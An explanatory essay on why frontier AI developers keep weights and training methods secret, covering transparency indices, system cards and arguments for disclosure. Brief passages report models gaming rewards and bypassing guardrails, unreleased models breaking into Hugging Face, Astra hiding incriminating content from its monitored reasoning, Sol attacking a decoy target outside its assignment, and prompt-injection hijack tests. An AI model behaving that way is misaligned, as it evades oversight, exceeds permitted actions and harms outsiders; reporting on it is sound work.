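# What frontier AI developers owe the public when they keep training methods and model weights secret

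## What frontier developers keep secret, and how that began

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. Anyone can use many of their products, but most of these companies publish little about how they train their models, and they keep the strongest ones on computers they control. This secrecy is fairly new. OpenAI started in 2015 with a promise to share its research, and Meta let outsiders download its main language models until April 2026.

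### How a developer makes a model

A large language model starts as a very long list of numbers with arbitrary values. The developer gives it a passage of text, and the model computes a probability for each word that might come next. A program compares these probabilities with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the numbers to make that word more probable. Pretraining repeats this process over an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes an early case, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion such numbers. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, but it could also translate, summarise and answer questions in a rudimentary way.

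A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI did this for ChatGPT using conversations in which people had written both the user's part and the AI's.

Training by reward usually follows. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training program adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When the scores reflect people's preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI used it on GPT-4 and reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it did not significantly affect exam results, which came mostly from pretraining. This later training improved factual accuracy and made the model keep more closely to the behaviour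 OpenAI wanted.

Reward training has since made models more capable too. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reward to work through a problem in writing before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. What a developer rewards also affects how a model behaves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, noted that more capable models become better at gaming their rewards and will bypass safety guardrails if cheating brings a higher score.

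A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training. They make up the model itself, stored as a file that can be copied like any other. Anyone who has the file can run the model and train it further for their own purposes without asking the developer.

Training methods are the data, code, model design, settings, and order of steps used to produce the weights. Some of these are bulky, but others are short enough for a person to memorize and take elsewhere. For example, OpenAI chose web pages for GPT-2 by taking those linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit with at least three "karma", a net count of approving votes. An unpublished finding of this kind, about how to train better or more cheaply, is called an algorithmic secret.

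The GPT-4 report contains a neat example of how a developer can publish half of a method. OpenAI wanted to know how well the model would predict text before paying for the full training run, so it trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the model's error in predicting the next word, C is the amount of computing used in training, and a, b and c are constants that OpenAI estimated from the small models. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error, even though the small models had used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. OpenAI published the formula and a chart showing how well it fit, but rescaled the computing axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1, which prevents readers from working out how much computing GPT-4 took.

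Releasing weights and explaining methods are separate decisions. In February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2 but held back the weights. Meta did roughly the reverse in October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) offers the model's weights for download and gives its size, 816 billion parameters, but does not describe its training data. "Open-weight" is therefore a more exact term than "open source" for a model that anyone may download.

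### Who can use a model, and who holds it

As of December 2026 frontier developers and their close competitors keep models in four different states, and all four have current examples.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model for programming and office work, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, invited people to modify it and run it on their own hardware (Khaleej Times, *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch*, 2026). Even very large open-weight models no longer need a data centre. Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers, although its licence puts some limits on commercial use.

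The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send their requests to the developer's service. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November 2026, works this way. Any member of the public can use it, and developers pay $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they send and $40 per million they receive. Because nobody outside Anthropic receives the weights, the company can add safeguards, watch for abuse or withdraw the model.

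Some closed models are available only to selected customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable carries strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do defensive or biomedical work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

The remaining models never leave the company, or have not left it yet. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that every major model spends months unreleased while its developer tests it. Employees may be using it for real work throughout, which is called internal deployment. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and that people inside the companies were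 debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. The sources are anonymous, but there is public evidence of some of the models. Mills cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. She also cites the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which unreleased models carried out. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

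### From open research to closed models

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit with no need to make money for shareholders and with $1 billion in pledges from its funders. It said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. The announcement did not require researchers to publish, and it did not mention trained models. In an early version of its mission page, OpenAI made the firmer commitment that "we will not keep information private for private benefit", but added that in the long term it expected to set up formal processes for keeping some technologies private for safety reasons.

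The release of GPT-2 was the first well-known use of that exception. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It released a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether withholding was right, but criticised how OpenAI did it, especially for hinting at dangers without providing evidence.

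OpenAI then released the model in steps, which it called staged release. In May 2019 it published a version with 345 million parameters and gave larger ones to selected partners for study. It released the full weights nine months after the first announcement, along with its own and its partners' findings. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, and OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason for the release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, however, had adapted GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, but it conceded that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build such a model without its help. The outcome is therefore equally consistent with the delay having been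 needless and with it having given others time to prepare.

With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI extended its secrecy from model weights to training methods and set no date for ending it. Its technical report disclosed that the model was a Transformer (the standard design for language models), pretrained on public and licensed data and then trained further with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the make-up of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and the safety implications of such models. The report included a long system card describing the model's risks and the safeguards against them. OpenAI also said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

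Secrecy extended to some model output in September 2024, when OpenAI decided to show users only a summary of the long chain of reasoning that o1 writes before answering. OpenAI argued that the raw reasoning would help it monitor the model for signs of manipulation, provided that nobody trained the model to make the reasoning presentable, and that without such training the text was unfit to show users. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. A rival could use the raw reasoning as training examples. Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he found it frustrating that customers pay for this text but never see it.

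Among the large American companies, Meta held out longest against secrecy. It released its Llama models with open weights and publicly championed the practice. Llama 4 then disappointed developers in April 2025, and two months later Meta announced a $14.3 billion deal that brought in Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI as its head of AI. The new team's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 and was the first Meta model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta also became more secretive about its methods. LeMagIT's *Muse Spark* notes that the company had usually been talkative about the design of its models but gave neither size nor architecture for this one, describing it only as small and fast.

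Six months later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, to itself (Kitson 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Chinese companies had continued to release weights in the meantime. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Keeping weights closed is thus a choice that some developers make for some models, and competitors of similar skill choose differently.

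### The reasons for secrecy

Misuse is the oldest of the stated reasons for secrecy. OpenAI worried about fake text in 2019, but by 2026 the concern was weapons. ABP Live's *Meta's New AI Is Inside Facebook, Instagram & WhatsApp* quotes remarks to Bloomberg in which Wang said that Meta's Muse Spark had set off warnings during early training, above all about biological risk.

Developers also worry about theft by someone who may simply want to own the model rather than do harm with it. AI Frontiers put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion in 2025 and argued that a foreign state might find it far more attractive to steal a finished model than to build one. Methods are at risk too. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and stole information about how its researchers design their models.

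OpenAI has openly cited competition as a reason for secrecy about GPT-4 and o1. Competition can also be a reason not to release a model at all. AI Frontiers argued that a system that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner if rivals cannot buy it.

Developers may also keep their training data secret to limit their legal exposure. A full account of the data would give evidence to any author, publisher or private person who wanted to sue over the use of their material. This is an inference from the developers' position. OpenAI did not give it as a reason for its silence about GPT-4's dataset, and Meta did not give it for Muse Spark.

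A single refusal can serve several of these ends. Withholding details of GPT-4's dataset keeps useful information from competitors, makes the model harder for malicious groups to reproduce, and leaves potential plaintiffs with less evidence, whichever of these OpenAI intended. Withholding Muse Spark's weights kept a model with worrying biological knowledge out of circulation and protected a very large investment. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a developer can be sincere about safety and still profit from secrecy. But an outsider who knows only that a company refused cannot tell which reason was decisive, or whether the company would have refused for that reason alone.

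Developers disagree about whether wide access to powerful AI makes it safer. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, in July 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that wide access protects against control by a few companies and governments, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and techniques behind China's open-weight models. OpenAI backed investment in open models but continued to sell closed ones.

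Three questions arise for everyone outside these companies. The first is how much disclosure a developer owes to people who bear the risks of its models without having agreed to them, and whether the answer differs for weights, methods and safety test results. The second is whether the money developers have spent, and the knowledge they gained from it, entitles them to a larger say than other people in the public debate about AI. The third is how developers' work should be checked. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". If he is right, someone else has to do the grading, and it is far from obvious who that should be, who should pay them, and how much of the secret material they would need to see.

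## What transparency means, and how much of it developers provide

Transparency means giving an audience information that it can understand and check. A developer can publish a great deal without being transparent if readers cannot understand or check what it published. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) describes transparency as the most widely cited principle in AI ethics, but says there is little agreement about what it means or whom it should serve. People often use the word to mean openness, explainability or accountability, which are related but distinct ideas.

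### Openness, explainability and accountability

Openness usually means that anyone can download a model's weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes openness from transparency, which it defines as public access to information. A company can have either without the other. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, scored 72 out of 100 for transparency while keeping its weights closed, whereas Alibaba of China released the weights of its Qwen 3 model and scored 26.

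Explainability is a property of the model rather than the company, and means the extent to which people can say why the model produced a particular output. A developer that published all its data and code might still be unable to explain an output, because it depends on billions of numbers that no person chose. A developer can also be transparent about a lack of explainability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less often puts incriminating information in it. Astra's written reasoning is therefore a poorer guide to what the model is doing, and outsiders know this because OpenAI published it.

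Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct to someone who can act if the answer is unsatisfactory. Publishing information does not give anyone that power. Amazon acknowledged to Wan and colleagues that it does not publicly disclose the information requested in 33 of their 100 questions, but the researchers had no power to demand more. A regulator with access to confidential test records could order a company to fix a fault even if the public never saw the records.

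### Information that people can use

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that releasing more information ends secrecy but not deception, and that people can place their trust well only if they can follow and test what others tell them. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, applied a similar idea to research data in its 2012 report *Science as an Open Enterprise*. It called for "intelligent openness", meaning that data should be accessible (people can find and obtain them), intelligible, assessable (people can judge how reliable they are) and usable. It also accepted that privacy, security and legitimate commercial interests set limits on openness.

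Publishing a model's weights without describing its training data meets some of these criteria well and others badly. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, is accessible and very usable, but it is not intelligible, since nobody can read its 816 billion numbers and learn what they do. Researchers can assess the model's behavior by testing it. But the file leaves out most of the model's history, so they cannot tell whether it had already seen the test questions in training, or whose books and messages Meta used.

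A long system card has roughly the opposite strengths. OpenAI's card for Astra is free to read, and much of it is in plain English. How far a reader can assess its results depends on the test. HealthBench Professional, for example, is a public set of medical questions for testing models. Longer answers tend to score higher on it, so OpenAI subtracts a penalty:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (average length − 2,000) / 500

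Astra had a raw score of 68.2 and an average length of 3,185 characters, which gives 64.7, the figure OpenAI reports. Any reader can check that subtraction. Checking the raw score means running the test, which an outsider with access to Astra could do because the questions are public. Running it is worthwhile because redoing the subtraction would not normally reveal a mistake in how the test was configured. OpenAI made such a mistake and replaced Astra's HealthBench figures on 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after publishing the card.

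Outsiders cannot repeat some of the most important tests. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its programming tool, and reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Nobody outside OpenAI has those tasks. OpenAI also identified misbehaviour by examining the model's written reasoning, which it found less revealing in Astra. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Astra received fewer flags because it behaved better or because it concealed misbehaviour better. OpenAI fairly advises readers to weigh the results alongside the limits of its monitoring, but they still have no way to check the figure.

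### Who can do what with the information

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who make or advise on policy. All three groups cared most about the accuracy of answers and the privacy of what users type. Only 28% of the users felt that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. The researchers recruited people through a paid survey site and personal contacts, so these percentages do not represent the general population. Still, the wide gap between users and builders is what one would expect if builders design the transparency documents.

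A useful disclosure for this audience can be very short. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of companies including Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI did not state whether or how the company would remove users' data from its training material on request. A person who knew the answer could use it to decide what to type, but could do little with a table of results from jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). OpenAI partly accommodates such readers by publishing the summary at the start of the Astra card as a separate page, the *Safety Overview*, for people who will not read the whole document.

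Researchers want enough detail to repeat the work. Twelve of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index published results on what their models can do, but only IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, released the code and prompts needed to rerun the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that figure, a high score could mean either that the model solved the problems or that it had memorized the answers.

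Outside evaluators don't work for the developer, but it lets them test its models, sometimes before release. They can work with confidential material, so a developer can be transparent to them without publishing anything. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, used 1,810 selected attacks to try to hijack Astra with malicious instructions hidden in material the model would read while working. The estimated success rate with 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for Sol. Most readers will see only the percentages, so they have to trust Gray Swan and OpenAI about the rest of the test.

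Governments can also keep information secret, and they can act on it. An official who learns of a dangerous fault can order a test or a delay, which a reader of a system card cannot do. However, Smith and colleagues cite research finding that the kind of documentation companies tend to publish does not necessarily give regulators what they need for enforcement, and that it soon becomes outdated as the system changes.

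A developer may have a good reason not to publish the details of a biological weapons test, because a malicious reader could learn from them. That reason applies much less to showing the details to a few evaluators with suitable clearance.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure what developers disclose. Researchers mainly from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published it since October 2023. A foundation model, such as a large language model, is one that people can adapt to many tasks. The researchers ask 100 questions about a company and its flagship model and give one point for each satisfactory disclosure.

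In the 2025 edition, 34 of these questions, or indicators, concern what went into the model, such as data, human labour and computing. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 concern what happens after release, including who uses the model, what the company forbids, and how it handles misuse.

The team has twice changed how it gathers information. In 2023 it searched for what ten companies had already made public. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, which could include newly disclosed information, and fourteen submitted them. In 2025 it contacted 23 companies, and only seven agreed to report. The team used company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings to compile reports on six more that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude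 helped the team search.

The indicator "compute provider" shows how a company earns or loses a point. It asks who supplied the computers for building the model. OpenAI answered in 2024 that it was Microsoft Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In 2025 the procedure for OpenAI's o3 model was this:

1. The team gave OpenAI a template with instructions and example disclosures. Companies had four weeks to answer all 100 questions, or up to six if they asked for more time.
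2. OpenAI submitted its report. On this question it disclosed nothing.
3. Two members of the team scored the item separately, as they did for every company and every question. Across all 1,300 decisions such pairs agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.
4. The team sent OpenAI its provisional scores with reasons and allowed a week for a first reply. Companies often used this stage to clarify or add to their answers, which raised their totals by 9.71 points on average.
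5. The final mark was 0. OpenAI received no points for any of the nine questions about computing.

Nine of the thirteen companies earned this point. Wan and colleagues call the question especially easy for most companies, and OpenAI had answered it a year earlier.

### The scores from 2023 to 2025

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score any company has received. xAI and the image company Midjourney shared that year's lowest score, 14.

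| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |

The rise in 2024 came partly from a new procedure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but companies could now fill gaps by answering the team's questions. On average, they made new information public on 16.6 indicators, and for three companies these answers supplied about half the points. The public benefited, but the new information came from asking companies directly, not from a change in what they volunteered.

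The fall in 2025 is even harder to interpret because the team rewrote the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same; 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by altering, splitting or merging old ones. Several indicators became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney entered for the first time with an average of 21.5, which lowered the overall figure.

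The published changes for the nine companies that appear in both years show an average fall of only five or six points, about a third of the 17-point fall that made the headlines. Large gains by IBM and Writer account for much of the difference, and the other seven companies fell by about 14 points on average. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the results. Its title is true of most of the companies, but the size of the decline depends heavily on how the average is calculated.

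Comparisons on single questions are more reliable than the totals. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. Meta had disclosed the number of chips used for an earlier Llama model (16,000), but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use. It also published no technical report for Llama 4. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it lost points in all three groups of indicators. It had led the first index but now ranked below Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

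Mistral, a French developer, fell furthest, from 55 to 18, and scored zero on the questions about what goes into a model. Part of the drop reflects a change of business, since its 2024 flagship had open weights and its 2025 flagship did not. Mistral had also stopped preparing its own report. In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Those that did not report may be more secretive, but the team also had little chance of finding facts that nobody had published.

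Almost every company is secretive about data and computing. Companies averaged 15% on the five questions about the properties of the training data, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight scored zero. Only IBM named the sources from which it licensed data. The average for computing was 26%. Only IBM and Writer said how much computing they used for the final training run, and only they gave a cost. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data.

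Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits and competition as general reasons for this silence. Google gave them a more specific reason, arguing that the amount of computing, combined with the model's size and design and a summary of the data, could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models. This is a serious argument, because facts that are harmless alone can be informative in combination. It supports withholding some of these facts from publication, but it does not show that all of them must stay secret or that a regulator should not see them.

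The index team takes the wide range of scores as evidence that companies have a choice. If outside pressures forced companies to stay silent, IBM could not have earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model. IBM's score does show that a company can publish such information and stay in business, but frontier developers may well have more to lose. IBM's model cost about a hundredth of what a frontier training run did in 2025, so rivals have less to learn from it. IBM also sells to businesses, which ask about a model's origins more often than consumers do.

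The December 2025 edition of the index appears to be the latest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the same study, not a new round of scoring.

### Two system cards of September 2026

The system cards that accompany new models provide more recent evidence. Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both describe testing in far more detail than the companies' silence in the index would suggest, but OpenAI's contains little comparable detail about training.

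In the Astra card's section on data and training, OpenAI devotes one sentence to the data, stating that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. A paragraph on training by reward adds little to what OpenAI published about o1 in 2024. The section does not give the model's size, the data sources or the amount of computing used. It is vaguer about the data than the 2023 GPT-4 report, which at least distinguished public from licensed material. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in the mix of pretraining data and in how it graded answers during reward training. A short section on this work lists the kinds of situations OpenAI trained on, such as resisting malicious instructions and responding to signs of mental distress, but it does not give quantities or explain how the grading worked.

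The accounts of the tests are much fuller. In one test, OpenAI used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model has to capture a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in the system running the test, which a model could reach only by attacking something outside its assignment. Sol made a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it captured the intended flag in 1.3% of attempts. OpenAI warns that a result of zero on two planted targets does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

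What this result means depends on how the model was trained. If a developer had drilled a model on very similar decoys, a score of zero would show that the model had learned to recognise decoys. In a revision on 9 September, OpenAI said it had not built training exercises to target this test, though it does penalise cheating wherever it occurs in training. That is helpful, but outsiders cannot check it because the training data is unpublished. Secrecy about methods therefore limits what people can learn from test results, even when the developer describes the tests well.

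In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that they have the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it has released. One of the tests it used was ExploitGym. Its results are not comparable with those of OpenAI's decoy test, despite the shared name, because Anthropic was measuring skill and OpenAI was measuring restraint. Anthropic also attributes one of its judgements to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, and refers readers to its August risk report, which it released in redacted form. The summary in Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise presents the model through tests done before release.

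The index compares what the two companies disclose about method more evenly, although it covers models from 2025. Anthropic earned three of the twelve points for data acquisition for Claude 4, and OpenAI earned one for o3. Neither earned any points for disclosing the properties of its data or its computing. Overall, Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI did, plus thirteen more. The two it missed were for disclosing the terms of its reward scheme for people who find faults and its policy on deleting users' data.

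Anthropic's cards are also longer. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's card for an earlier model stingy after Anthropic's "giant doorstops". A longer card gives readers more tests and caveats, but it doesn't necessarily reveal more about training.

### What a disclosure score can and cannot show

The team behind an index of this kind checks whether a company has answered each question. The team cannot open the company's files to verify the answer, so a false answer in the right form would earn the point.

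Companies do publish false statements, sometimes through carelessness. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The original said that Anthropic had trained the model on only the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a well-known set of visual reasoning problems. The *System Card* (2025) now explains that Anthropic had trained it on a reshuffled mixture of the public training puzzles and the public test puzzles. Anthropic also replaced a chart of scores on the public test puzzles with scores on a separate set that it had not used in training. The mistake concerned the kind of overlap between training and test data that makes a test score misleading, and Anthropic announced it itself. Someone who only counted disclosures would have given the original statement as much credit as the correction.

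The scoring also gives every question equal weight. Naming a cloud provider earns one point, and so does publishing the results of risk tests when the model is released, which only four of the thirteen companies did. A reader who cares mostly about dangerous abilities will learn more from the questions about them than from the total score. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects every company's published answers.

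Since 2025 the team has let a company earn a point without disclosing information if it names another party that holds the facts, and the team usually accepts a clear statement that a contract forbids disclosure. This is reasonable, since a company cannot publish information it does not have, but it makes high scores harder to interpret. Writer received full marks for data on how people use its model, even though no company published detailed figures on the amount of use. It had explained that it lacks such information from its business customers, and presumably earned some of its points that way. The team gives no credit for withholding information for reasons of competition or security, however good the reasons. Anthropic therefore earned no points on the 27 questions it answered by calling the information proprietary, nor did Google when it gave specific reasons for withholding a fact,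 as it sometimes did.

Scores also depend on how skilfully a company answers. Nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples the index team supplied. The Stanford research centre that houses the index has separate partnerships with IBM and Google. The team discloses both and reports that they did not affect the scores, and Google's middling result shows no sign of favouritism.

For each of the six companies that did not report, the AI agent found relevant material that the human experts had missed, covering between 8 and 17 indicators. The experts also found material that the agent had missed, and they had to discard irrelevant results from its search. Information that specialists overlook after weeks of searching is only nominally public, and an ordinary user is unlikely ever to find it.

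Transparency scores are most reliable as a record of what developers don't disclose. Only someone with access to the model can check whether a company's claim about its safety tests is true, but anyone can see that OpenAI named its cloud provider in 2024 and declined to in 2025.

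## Why a private company might owe the public information

Most companies are entitled to keep secrets. A carmaker, for example, does not have to publish its costs or the design of next year's engine. When OpenAI declined in 2025 to name its cloud provider, it wronged someone only if it owed them that information. Anyone who demands disclosure therefore has to explain why the company owes it.

### Why secrecy is the normal case

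The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* describes a cook called Ginger who, after weeks of failures, works out an excellent recipe for spicy noodles and keeps it in her head. It is hard to deny that she has some claim to control it. If Fred wants the recipe, he can buy it on condition that he tells nobody. Otherwise, he can eat something else or invent his own. The argument descends from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people come to own unowned things by working on them. It holds only if Ginger's control leaves nobody else worse off.

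Intellectual property protection is also defended as an incentive, because a company that spends heavily on research will struggle to recover the money if rivals can copy the results for free. This argument works well for patents, since an inventor must publish the invention in return for a temporary monopoly. The holder of a trade secret publishes nothing and can keep the secret forever, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trade secrets the most troubling form of intellectual property from this point of view. But the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, who criticize patents, think that a head start, secrecy and add-on services give inventors enough reward.

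These arguments justify a presumption in favour of secrecy, but other considerations can outweigh it. Four might do so for frontier developers: the risks they impose, the power they hold, the public material they use and the promises they have made.

### Imposed risk

The argument from risk starts from Locke's condition, since a secret that hides a hazard can leave other people worse off.

1. People exposed to a serious hazard that they did not choose have a claim to the information they need to protect themselves.
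2. Frontier developers expose people to such hazards.
3. Some of the necessary information is in the developers' hands alone.
4. Therefore developers owe those people that information.

The owner of a chemical plant should tell a family living downwind which gases could escape, how dangerous they are and what to do if they smell one. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate and killed thousands of people nearby. Most residents did not know what the plant stored, and local doctors did not know how to treat people who had breathed the gas. The neighbours' need for safety information does not entitle them to the plant's manufacturing process, because knowing the temperatures and catalysts that make its pesticide cheaper than a rival's would not help them escape or help a doctor treat them.

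Ginger's noodles are a smaller example. If they contain peanuts, she has to tell her customers, because some of them could die. That means revealing a little of her secret recipe, but she can keep the harmless parts to herself.

The US Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which Congress passed in 1986 after the Bhopal gas leak, lets a company withhold the exact identity of a chemical if it can justify calling it a trade secret. The company must still report the general class of chemical, and it must give the name to a doctor who needs it to treat a patient.

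A frontier developer owes the public information about its models' dangerous abilities, the failures of their safeguards and any serious incidents, because these can harm outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to bear the risk of a break-in by another company's unreleased models. It had a claim to know how the attack happened and whether it could happen again, but not how those models were trained.

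A developer could object to the comparison because chemists can measure how poisonous a gas is, whereas experts disagree about whether AI models will ever cause a catastrophe. The developer could also argue that if a speculative hazard created a duty to disclose, almost any company would owe the public almost any information.

Much of the case for disclosure rests on developers' own statements. Transformer noted in May 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that their models were close to helping non-experts make biological weapons, and that Google thought Gemini might reach a dangerous level of hacking ability within months. A company that cites danger to justify withholding a model cannot dismiss that danger when people ask about it. Disagreement about the risks is also a reason to want evidence. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) acknowledges that views differ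 on whether and when models could pose catastrophic risks, and argues that published test results would help policymakers decide whether more regulation is needed.

Disclosure is harder for AI than for chemicals in one respect. Telling a neighbourhood that a plant stores chlorine does not teach anyone to make it, but the details of how a model was tested for biological weapons risks could help an attacker. In such cases, the public may have to receive only the developer's conclusion, while biosecurity officials get the details and use them to prepare.

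### Power over other people

Some people would have a complaint against a developer even if its models were perfectly safe. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. Those who govern go further, since they settle and enforce the rules by which an institution works. His argument is roughly this:

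1. Those who govern others must do so by fair procedures and with the right to do so.
2. The people they govern must be able to tell whether this is the case.
3. They cannot tell unless those in power can explain how they reach decisions.
4. Some companies govern people by means of computer systems, including AI.
5. Therefore these companies owe the people they govern an explanation.

Lazar supports the demand for publicity with a thought experiment. A town appoints 100 special constables by having a computer choose them secretly at random, and it keeps no record of the choice. One of them stops you in the street and orders you to pick up rubbish you did not drop. She may be a real constable, but she cannot prove it, and neither you nor a passer-by has any reason to treat her order as binding. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed.

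One objection is that a government might follow fair rules and have every right to rule even if ordinary citizens could not find out whether it did. Lazar replies that equality depends partly on how people understand their relations with one another, so people who cannot tell whether others treat them as equals are not equals. This reply may not persuade someone who thinks a government's legitimacy does not depend on what citizens know about it. It is harder to deny the practical point that nobody can hold the powerful to rules without knowing whether they follow them.

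One of Lazar's examples is GPT-4. When it refused a request, the user could not tell whether a separate filter, the original training or the later fine-tuning had caused the refusal, and its refusals were only loosely related to OpenAI's terms of service. He thought Anthropic had done better by publishing a "constitution", a set of principles for Claude's behaviour, although it was still unclear how Claude applied them.

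Lazar thinks companies owe these explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts instead with the individual a decision affects. One of her cases is IMPACT, a system Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to rate its teachers. The city used the ratings when deciding whom to fire, but the model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain it. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

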